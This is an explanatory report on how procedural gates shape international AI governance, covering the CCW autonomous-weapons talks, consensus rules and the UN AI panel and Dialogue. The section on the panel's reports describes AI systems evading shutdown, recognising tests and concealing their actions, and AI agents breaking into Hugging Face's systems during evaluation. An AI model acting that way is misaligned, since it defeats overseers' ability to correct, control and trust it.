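# Agenda-Setting Gates in International AI Governance Forums

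## What an agenda-setting gate is and what forms it takes

An agenda-setting gate is a rule or settled practice that determines whether an international body may discuss an issue, study it or make rules on it. For example, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons but could not agree to "negotiate" a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter piece for the advocacy group Lex International, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that "elaborate" replaced it at about half past three on the final night.

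People close to the talks disagree about how far apart "elaborate" and "negotiate" are. Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that after more than ten years of discussion states had at last launched work on an international instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported both reactions. The verb alone does little to resolve the disagreement, because states had already told a group of experts in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The new part in 2026 was the object, "an instrument". The treaty's supporters did not get the negotiating mandate they wanted, which would have been a decision to start writing an agreed text with a treaty as the stated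 goal.

Gates arise from the way international bodies are set up and run. States create each body for a task and set out the task and its limits in a mandate. They then add rules of procedure, and habits develop around those rules. A formal clause that excludes military matters can keep an issue out of a body or let it in only for discussion, and so can a chair's informal preference for short meetings.

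### The path of an issue

An issue that becomes international law usually passes through seven steps. Bodies may merge or repeat steps, and a non-binding instrument stops at the sixth.

| Step | What happens | Gates that can stop the issue here |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A state, an official or a chair asks the body to take up the issue | Scope limit |
| Agenda item | The body gives the issue a place in a meeting | Scope limit; selection by a chair or host; consensus |
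| Study | Experts examine the issue and report | Consensus on what the experts may look at |
| Negotiating mandate | States decide to start writing an agreed text | Prior-study requirement; consensus; treaty or non-binding instrument |
| Text | Delegates draft and bargain over wording | Consensus; treaty or non-binding instrument |
| Adoption | The body accepts the text | Consensus |
| Entry into force | Enough states join for a treaty to bind them | None of the five; each government decides for itself |

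Autonomous weapons have spent most of their time in the third row. Digital Watch, in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists three informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then a decision in 2016 to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since. In 2023 states told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in a United Nations document (2025). The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting (2026) that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Twelve years separate the first expert meeting from the November conference, and at the end of that period states were still arguing over whether they had reached the fourth row.

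### Five gates

The earliest gate is a scope limit, a clause in a mandate that excludes a class of issues. A proposal on an excluded issue fails before anyone has to argue about its merits. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, covers only civilian AI. Sometimes the limit is a single word. The full name of the CCW's expert group refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes delegations disagreeing over whether to keep that word in the text. An instrument that covered only some types of autonomous weapon would leave the others without new rules. The group's December 2025 draft also has a phrase that limits the definition to the scope of the CCW. The phrase is in square brackets, which mark wording that is still disputed.

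Under a prior-study requirement, experts must report on an issue before states may start to write rules on it. The obvious case for this is that delegates who do not understand a technology will regulate it badly. But if states can always ask for another year of study, they can use the requirement to avoid ever deciding. The 2023 mandate did set a deadline, requiring the group to report to the review conference at the end of 2026. Shortly before that conference, Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), argued jointly with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots that the study had served its purpose. They said the group's report set out elements for an instrument and that states could negotiate on that basis.

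When states disagree about what an issue should result in, they can also block it or let it through in a weaker form. Governments will sign a non-binding instrument, such as a recommendation or a declaration, whose contents they would never accept in a treaty, because it creates no legal obligation. States can also postpone the dispute. The 2023 mandate asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the Government of the Netherlands, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called the whole passage a carefully crafted formula. It let states that wanted a treaty and states that did not work on the same text for three years. In November 2026 they postponed the question again. According to Anews, the experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (a treaty attached to the main convention).

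Selection by a chair or host, who decides which topics get time, is the hardest of the five forms to see because often no rule governs it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. The meeting's president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, explained that he had been nominated on the understanding that it would take this shortened form. Delegations went straight to the draft report and skipped the general debate, in which a state can usually raise whatever it likes, so there was no time for other topics even though none had been banned. Chairs can also shape the agenda by writing the first draft of a report, because the other participants then have to argue to remove what it includes. Stop Killer Robots (2026), in a guide to the year's procedure, told readers to expect the expert group's chair to circulate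 a draft report that included the text of the elements.

The remaining gate, consensus, can apply at nearly every step. At the November 2026 conference, Russia used it to oppose the agenda on Monday and the use of a verb on Saturday. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, complained that disputes over procedure had also kept states from reviewing how well governments carry out the existing convention, a task unrelated to AI.

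### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

Under consensus, a forum adopts a decision without a vote if no state present formally objects. The chair reads out the decision, asks for objections and, if there are none, declares it adopted. A delegation can be part of the consensus and still criticise the text in a statement afterwards. Unanimity is stricter because every state must vote in favour, so silence is not enough, though bodies differ on how they treat abstentions. Under majority voting, a proposal passes when a set fraction of the votes, such as more than half or two thirds, supports it, and the states that voted against it must accept the result.

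The difference matters for autonomous weapons. In October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, with 163 states in favor. Within the CCW itself, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties by August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. If the campaign's count is right, a bare majority existed before the conference opened, but it had no formal weight under the CCW's procedure. Any single country can thwart an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

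A majority vote still would not have bound Russia or the United States. Treaties bind only the states that join them, so a country that loses a vote on a mandate can decline to join the resulting treaty. Forums use consensus partly in the hope that a weaker agreement that includes the main military powers will be worth more than a stronger one without them.

In a body of 128 states, consensus can easily fail even when each state is unlikely to object. If each of n states independently has the same chance p of not objecting, a proposal passes with probability pⁿ. With 128 states, that is about 28% when p is 99% and about 88% when p is 99.9%. For an even chance of success, p must be about 99.5%. A body of 20 members with p at 99% would pass the same proposal about 82% of the time. A body of 128 that voted by simple majority would pass it about 99% of the time even if each state had only a 60%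 chance of voting yes.

An issue is less likely to pass when it needs consensus more than once. If it faces four decisions in a row (the agenda, the study, the negotiating mandate and the final text), p stays at the generous 99.9%, and the four decisions are also independent, the issue passes all of them about 60% of the time. With p at 99%, it passes all four less than 1% of the time. Bundling adds to the difficulty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so an objection to one paragraph can hold up all the others.

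These figures show how quickly small chances of objection add up, but they are not a forecast, because states do not decide independently. States follow their allies and drop minor complaints in exchange for something else. They also dislike objecting alone, since a lone objector takes all the blame and will soon want favours from the same people.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose 126 states are certain not to object and the other two each have a 50% chance of objecting. The proposal passes a quarter of the time if those two decide independently, and half the time if one always follows the other. The 28% figure is therefore probably much too low for a bland proposal, and much too high for one that a determined government opposes on principle, which has no chance of passing.

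Governments are reluctant to object alone, and one that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet as long as another is willing to block it. So when only one government objects openly, several may oppose the proposal.

The proposal also changes while states bargain over it. Løvold describes supporters of a treaty giving up one phrase after another through the last night, until both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone. Everyone then joined the consensus. The consensus rule mostly weakens proposals rather than blocking them, so a count of failed proposals would record that conference as a success.

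### Power over the agenda

Political scientists had worked out much of this for town halls and legislatures long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in the city of New Haven by asking who got their way in decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied a year later in "Two Faces of Power" that studying decisions misses the issues that never come up for one. Stone (2006) calls the article an attempt to identify a fundamental feature of the political process. The introductory textbook at SLCC Pressbooks covers the idea under the heading "mobilization of bias", meaning that procedures and habits favour some conflicts and keep others out of politics.

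Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named this practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Under the article's strict test for power, two parties must want different things, and one must give way because it fears losing something it values more than what it gives up. A consensus rule fits this test fairly well. The majority in Geneva wanted a treaty mandate and gave it up, plausibly because the alternative was getting nothing.

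They also warn against inferring power from a record of wins. A US president who sends Congress only bills it will like gets them all enacted, but this is little evidence of his power over Congress. The same is true of a group of states whose text is adopted after they cut everything that one opponent would have blocked.

Critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen, and Bachrach and Baratz were still defending the concept in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to Geoffrey Debnam. The problem is real, but it is milder for international bodies than for city politics in New Haven, because mandates are public, drafts show disputed words in brackets, and campaigners report on informal talks. Issues that nobody bothers to propose still can't be observed, and there may be many of them.

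The later idea of negative agenda power makes the mechanism more exact. *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins's 2005 study of the US House of Representatives, places each existing policy and the centre of opinion in the House on a line from left to right. When the House votes on a policy to the left of its centre, the policy moves right, and when it votes on one to the right, the policy moves left. Suppose the leaders of a left-wing majority party block every bill that would move policy right, for example by declining to schedule a committee hearing or by delaying the bill. Only leftward changes then reach a vote, and most of the party supports each of them. Cox and McCubbins say the example exaggerates, since both parties will accept moves in the "wrong" direction when an existing policy is extreme enough. But leaders can still shape policy by blocking bills, without pressuring any member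 to vote differently.

The same model applies to a consensus body, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 0 is no rule on some weapon, the current position, and 10 is a complete ban. Each state prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. If the middle state's ideal is 7, a majority vote can bring the rule to 7. Under consensus, the rule can go only as far as the most reluctant state will accept. If that state's ideal is 1, it will accept anything up to 2, because it prefers no rule to anything above 2. If its ideal is 0, no rule passes, whatever the other 127 states want.

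A majority in the US House can in principle overrule a chair who blocks a bill, although Cox and McCubbins think that doing so usually takes too much effort. In a body that works by consensus, the majority has no such power. A state can also gain from procedure without a full veto. *Limited Obstruction*, which formally models delay in the US Senate, finds that even a modest right to obstruct gives its holder considerable influence over an agenda that somebody else officially controls. At a five-day conference, for example, an early dispute about the agenda uses up time that the other side needs later in the week.

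Cox and McCubbins describe a trade-off that may explain why states accept this. More veto power makes it harder for a group to do anything, while more power to propose exposes each member to decisions that the others push through. The more the members differ, the more they will want vetoes, and the more the group's value to them lies in keeping certain subjects off the agenda. A body that contains both the leading developers of AI weapons and the governments that want to ban them is about as mixed as a group can be, so the theory predicts something like a consensus rule.

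### Two errors

A gate can fail by letting in a premature rule (a false positive) or by keeping out a rule that people needed (a false negative). A premature rule is one that a body adopts before anyone understands the problem well enough, so that it misses its target or does avoidable harm. People usually expect a stricter gate to let in fewer premature rules but keep out more needed ones.

Both worries appear in the talks on autonomous weapons. One is that a needed rule will be kept out or let in too late. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blamed years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" consensus, and her organisation warned that civilians would stay exposed while militaries adopted the technology. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria voiced the opposite worry in the expert group, warning that a poor definition could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries".

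Austria was also one of the seven countries that proposed in November 2026 to open negotiations, so a government can hold both fears at once. It worried that states might adopt a bad definition "just for the sake of achieving consensus". In that case consensus, the strictest of the five gates, would itself have produced the bad rule. States need no reason to object or concede under consensus, so they adopt whichever rule nobody blocked, whether or not anyone yet understands the weapon.

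## The UN's AI panel and dialogue: civilian AI only, and evidence without recommendations

The UN General Assembly can decide by majority if necessary, so a lone objector cannot keep AI off its agenda as one can in the CCW. The Assembly used other gates when it created its own AI bodies. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel consists of 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution allows discussion of almost any civilian AI issue, but neither body can make rules.

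### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

The Assembly excludes military AI in the resolution's preamble, where it notes that the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". A lawyer might call this a weak limit, because preambles usually explain a resolution while the numbered clauses contain its decisions, but the panel has followed it strictly.

Clause 1 tasks the panel with issuing assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", with one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel therefore reports evidence but does not tell governments what to do. Because it is restricted to existing research, it can point out that nobody has published an important test, but it can't run the test itself. This matters because AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test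 data that developers choose to share, according to the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

The same clause sets the resolution's loosest gate by letting the panel add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The panel can therefore take up a new civilian topic without any government's permission.

Clause 4 sets up the Dialogue and lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
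- gaps in capacity, such as computing power and skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" comes before the list, so governments can raise other civilian subjects too. The text limits what they can do at the Dialogue far more than what they can talk about. They may "discuss" cooperation and "share" good practice, but no clause lets the meeting adopt, recommend or negotiate anything.

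Clause 5 also limits the Dialogue to two days a year, alongside another UN conference. Under clause 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs pick the main topics and write the summary afterwards. The Assembly wrote their power over topics into the mandate, whereas a chair's power over topics at the CCW rests on habit.

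Only clause 8 provides for agreement among governments, and not until 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will then hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to set up both bodies. The first Dialogue therefore had no route to an agreed text, and after the second, governments can agree on something closer to a list of priorities than a set of rules.

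The last gate is renewal. Under clause 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on continuing both bodies during the Compact's review, in the session that opens in September 2027. A government that wants to close either body, or give it more power, can try then. The panel members' terms run to February 2029. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that participants at a July discussion saw a mismatch between those terms and the Dialogue's mandate to meet only once more. The text is less clear about that limit, since clause 5 makes the Dialogue annual with no end date, while clause 6 fixes a place only for 2026 and 2027. No clause covers what happens if the Assembly decides nothing.

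### How the military exclusion hardened

Three earlier drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (rev2, rev3 and rev4) show that the exclusion of military AI started as little more than a passing description. Negotiators also kept changing what governments would produce at the end of the process across these drafts.

| Version | What "non-military" applies to | What governments would produce |
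|---|---|---|
| rev2 | The commitments in the Global Digital Compact | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review |
| rev3 | The resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| rev4 | The resolution and all activities of the panel and the Dialogue | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text | Same as rev4 | "Common understandings", through consultations |

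Under rev2, the panel could have studied military AI and argued that the word "non-military" described a different document. Under rev3, that would have been harder to defend but still arguable, because a resolution can leave out a subject without forbidding a panel to study it. Rev4 ruled out that argument by applying the non-military limit to what the two bodies do, and the final text kept that limit.

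The outcomes column has a less regular pattern. The planned outcome grew from a chapter into a full resolution, then shrank to a declaration, and finally lost the words "declaration" and "negotiations". Rev3 introduced both the stronger outcome and the first real military limit, which looks like a trade, but this is a guess because the drafts don't record who asked for what.

Developing countries made gains in the same rounds. In rev2, the subject of capacity read only "capacity gaps". By rev3, it included access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and the drafters had added open-source software as a seventh subject. When the Assembly adopted the text, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still held to its core priorities, including capacity-building.

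In its 2026 report, the panel said it had excluded military applications and lethal autonomous weapons because of the resolution. It also excluded the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. It did cover misuse by non-state actors, which it listed among the areas where the evidence is still too thin for confident conclusions. The Assembly never defined "military domain", so the panel has to draw the line itself. This is difficult because research on whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is much the same for a terrorist as for a soldier.

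UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Dialogue with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons, as Tanner and colleagues record, but the exclusion prevented the Dialogue from considering them.

### The vote on the panel

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, although the United States could easily have asked for a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* covers both decisions.

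In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the panel, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. If the appointment had required consensus, the US objection would have left the panel without members.

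The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She was arguing for a limit on the scope of the UN as a whole, which would make the details of resolution 79/325 largely irrelevant.

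The complaint about regulation does not fit the two bodies well, because neither can regulate anything. UNRIC's *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Human rights, one of the core missions on the US list, is also one of the Dialogue's seven subjects. But a government that fears binding rules in ten years has a reason to object to the study that might lead to them, and objecting is easiest at the start, before anyone has invested much in the process.

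Most of the replies addressed points other than the objection about competence. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, came closest to answering the objection. Its delegate said AI creates an interdependence that calls for frameworks "that no State can build by itself". In its later report, the panel took it as a premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale, which is the point the United States disputes.

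Although the US government had opposed the Dialogue, it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the July meeting, where she spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

### What the panel reported and who made the recommendations

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report included a good deal of material about AI safety. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It also reported that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% in China.

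Its best-known finding is that policymakers face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can make large decisions now without enough science, or wait for the science and perhaps find that it is too late to intervene. The release accompanying the report centred on this warning (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). After listing possible responses, such as harder tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release, the panel called the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

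The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

Parts of the report still come close to advice. The panel described platforms for structured dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists as "critical", said that "more sustained processes are needed", and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also wrote that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary codes and technical standards. Some of these sentences would fail a strict reading of "non-prescriptive", since what counts as balanced is partly a political judgement. The panel is itself a UN body, so it could also be accused of self-interest in calling a UN platform promising.

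Guterres gave the advice that the co-chairs withheld. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, as Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported. The resolution does not stop the Secretary-General from making recommendations. Governments therefore received both the evidence and a recommendation at the launch, but only the evidence came from the panel.

The thematic briefs have stretched the formula further. The report had named possible subjects including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The first brief instead assessed a breach in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The panel published it on 21 September, timed for the week when world leaders gather in New York. In its release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control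 Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

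Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, turned this into a demand in its headline. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an Italian technology site's report, went further and said the panel was telling governments to introduce protections before science can explain such incidents. The panel's own release is more careful, and attributes the call for new safeguards to one member, the engineer Qinghua Lu, in a quotation. The distinction matters for the panel's mandate, but few newspaper readers will notice it. People can take an expert body's evidence as a recommendation even when the body makes none, especially when the evidence is alarming.

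### The climate panel and the argument about independence

The UN has encouraged comparison of its AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reported that the new panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate. Both panels assess published research instead of doing their own, and both try to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

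The IPCC and the AI panel differ in who controls the wording. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with scientists present to defend the underlying chapters. The AI panel's report doesn't need government approval. In it, the panel claimed "full discretion over the inclusion of the content" and described the result as a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point. Governments have input before and after the writing. They can nominate experts, the Assembly appoints the members, and the co-chairs hear governments' views in an Assembly session up to twice a year.

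This arrangement makes the panel fast and fairly blunt. It published the September brief about two months after the breach became public. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States, which had voted against the panel's appointment, could have held up each sentence about an American company. Any government that disliked the claim that current safeguards are "unravelling" could have bargained for a milder word.

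Line-by-line approval also makes it harder for a government to dismiss a summary the next year, because it has accepted every sentence. No government has approved the AI panel's report, so each is free to ignore it. Speed is probably worth more than that commitment for a technology that changes this quickly. Forgoing approval will look like a worse choice if governments treat the panel's work as somebody else's opinion when the panel comes up for renewal in 2027.

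Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He warned that institutions that lose this balance lose authority and decline.

Critics have already questioned the panel's independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained on the appointments because it objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a critique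 in Tech Policy Press. According to its title, as listed by Tanner and colleagues, the report "does not establish its independence".

The resolution offers partial protection against conflicts of interest. Rev2 only encouraged candidates to disclose them, while drafts from rev3 on required it. But the resolution does not bar candidates with conflicts or require the panel to publish the disclosures. It also encourages companies and foundations, as well as states, to help fund the panel and the dialogue, although the final text makes donors' voluntary contributions public.

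Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political. The report defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which he said leaves out the people who design and train them. Policymakers who borrow the definition may write rules that overlook those people. He conceded that the panel also called design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm, but thought that much of the report undermined this.

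Salvaggio has a point about the definition, since governments copy definitions, but he overstates the case against the report as a whole. In a section on the concentration of AI development in a handful of firms, the panel wrote that private companies make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. That makes it hard to argue that the report erases human responsibility. He is more persuasive in his broader claim that an expert body barred from making recommendations still makes political choices, because it has to decide what to define, what to count and what to put first.

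### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend and 163 sent delegations, among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They used their power over topics lightly. The United Nations page for the meeting shows how the seven subjects went into four sessions without losing any:

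| Session | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility of governance approaches |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

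The preceding consultation lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs named after the meeting. They are AI's promise for development, provided that people weigh the opportunities against the risks; the divides in infrastructure and skills; human rights, with special attention to children; and the need for international cooperation on compatible approaches. Three of these match sessions of the Dialogue almost exactly. The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI contributed only its second subject, compatibility. On safety, the four areas include harms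 to children and a general mention of risk, but not testing of advanced models, loss of control or human oversight. CADE's list of the summary's recurring themes has the same emphasis, covering divides, capacity, human rights and children, and cooperation.

So the subject that most non-government groups ranked first has no area of its own, but it was still discussed. The transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the session on it lasted nearly three hours. Panellists there said that safeguards must cover a system's whole life, not just its training, according to eTrade for all. Bengio and Ressa also presented the panel's report, including its warnings about control, to the full meeting.

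The word "convergence" may explain the gap. A co-chair looking for points on which everyone is moving closer will leave out whatever the participants dispute, however many of them care about it. In Geneva the US delegate stressed adoption and growth, while the EU's warned against a race to the bottom. Given those positions, safety is an unlikely point of convergence. A summary of agreement can exclude a contested issue much as a consensus rule does, without any state having to object. Alternatively, the co-chairs may have given governments' priorities more weight than everyone else's, or thought children's safety was the most concrete point on offer. The published areas fit all three explanations.

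Capacity-building and safety also overlap more than the rankings make it seem. Urvashi Aneja, who directs a research studio in Goa, told the Dialogue that one of the least-discussed divides is "the lack of oversight capacity". Developing countries want help with testing AI systems, setting standards for what governments buy, and reporting incidents. A government asking for this help would probably call it capacity-building, while a safety campaigner would call it safety. Some of the disagreement in the consultation could therefore be about labels, but surely not all of it, since most capacity-building concerns computing power, data and training.

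In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue aim for a more ambitious result, a roadmap whose first annex would be a common framework for testing the most advanced AI models. The resolution doesn't forbid governments from discussing such a framework, but it doesn't let the Dialogue adopt one. Participants in the Brookings discussion described the Geneva meeting as a glass half full, and some found it abstract.

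### Whether expert study has to come first

The Assembly created an expert panel and a forum for governments, the Dialogue, in one resolution. The resolution does not require the panel to study a topic before the Dialogue discusses it. The only formal link between the two is that the panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue (clauses 1 and 5). Under clause 7, the co-chairs choose the Dialogue's topics and need not consult the panel.

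More surprisingly, clause 8 does not mention the panel's report. Under the clause, when governments try to agree on common understandings in 2027, they are to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders". Governments will surely read the report, and it can reach them through the co-chairs' summaries, but they could agree on their priorities without citing any of its findings.

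The first year's schedule also supports this, because the agenda was largely in place before the panel released its report. The co-chairs published their four proposed clusters before they invited governments to apply to co-chair the sessions, with applications due by 28 May. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened.

The Dialogue can also influence the panel. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments used that offer often, they could steer what the experts study, which is nearly the opposite of a prior-study requirement.

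Governments could still come to treat the panel's reports as an informal requirement for agreement. The EU told the Dialogue that governance needs a credible, independent scientific baseline, and a government that wanted delay could use this to demand another annual report before anyone agrees on anything. That government would have to explain away the panel's own warning that clear evidence may come too late to use.

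## Autonomous weapons: consensus on whether to negotiate

The UN's AI panel and Dialogue cover only civilian AI, so governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have mostly taken the issue to the CCW. The convention, which states adopted in 1980, has a main text of general provisions and separate protocols for particular weapons. A country that joins must accept at least two protocols. The first three, from 1980, deal with weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, with mines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. States added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and rules on explosive remnants of war in 2003. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

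The laser ban is a useful precedent for supporters of a treaty because states adopted it before any army had made much use of such lasers in war. The convention has produced less since then. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's coverage, describes 30 years without a new law on weapons. That slightly understates the record, since a protocol was added in 2003, but the protocol's main purpose is to make states clean up after a war, and it bans no weapon.

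### Where the consensus rule comes from

The convention's text does not require consensus to open talks on a new protocol. Under Article 8, any party can propose one. If a majority of the parties, and at least 18, agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference and invite all states. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 as ready to negotiate. On the campaign's figures, supporters might therefore have had just enough states to use Article 8 if all of them had been willing to bypass Russia and the United States, which is doubtful.

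Finishing a protocol this way would be harder than starting one. Under the same article, the conference has to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus. So a majority could probably open negotiations without Russia's consent but not conclude them. Panama raised Article 8 as an option at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, citing a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Panama's statement is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

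For the rest of the convention's business, consensus is largely an entrenched habit. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, calls it a practice and notes that members cannot fall back on a vote, even in procedural disputes. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who thinks it has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement".

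States have also written their habit of deciding by consensus into the expert group's mandates. The 2021, 2023 and 2026 mandates all contain the words "by consensus", so the group could not start voting even if most members wanted to. In its September 2026 report, the group recommended that the review conference also decide on its future work by consensus.

### From "discuss" to "formulate"

Since 2013 the parties have given their experts a series of tasks, each a little more ambitious than the last.

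| Year | What states told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" at an informal meeting |
| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations, as a formal group |
| 2019 | Clarify and develop aspects of a "normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
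| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

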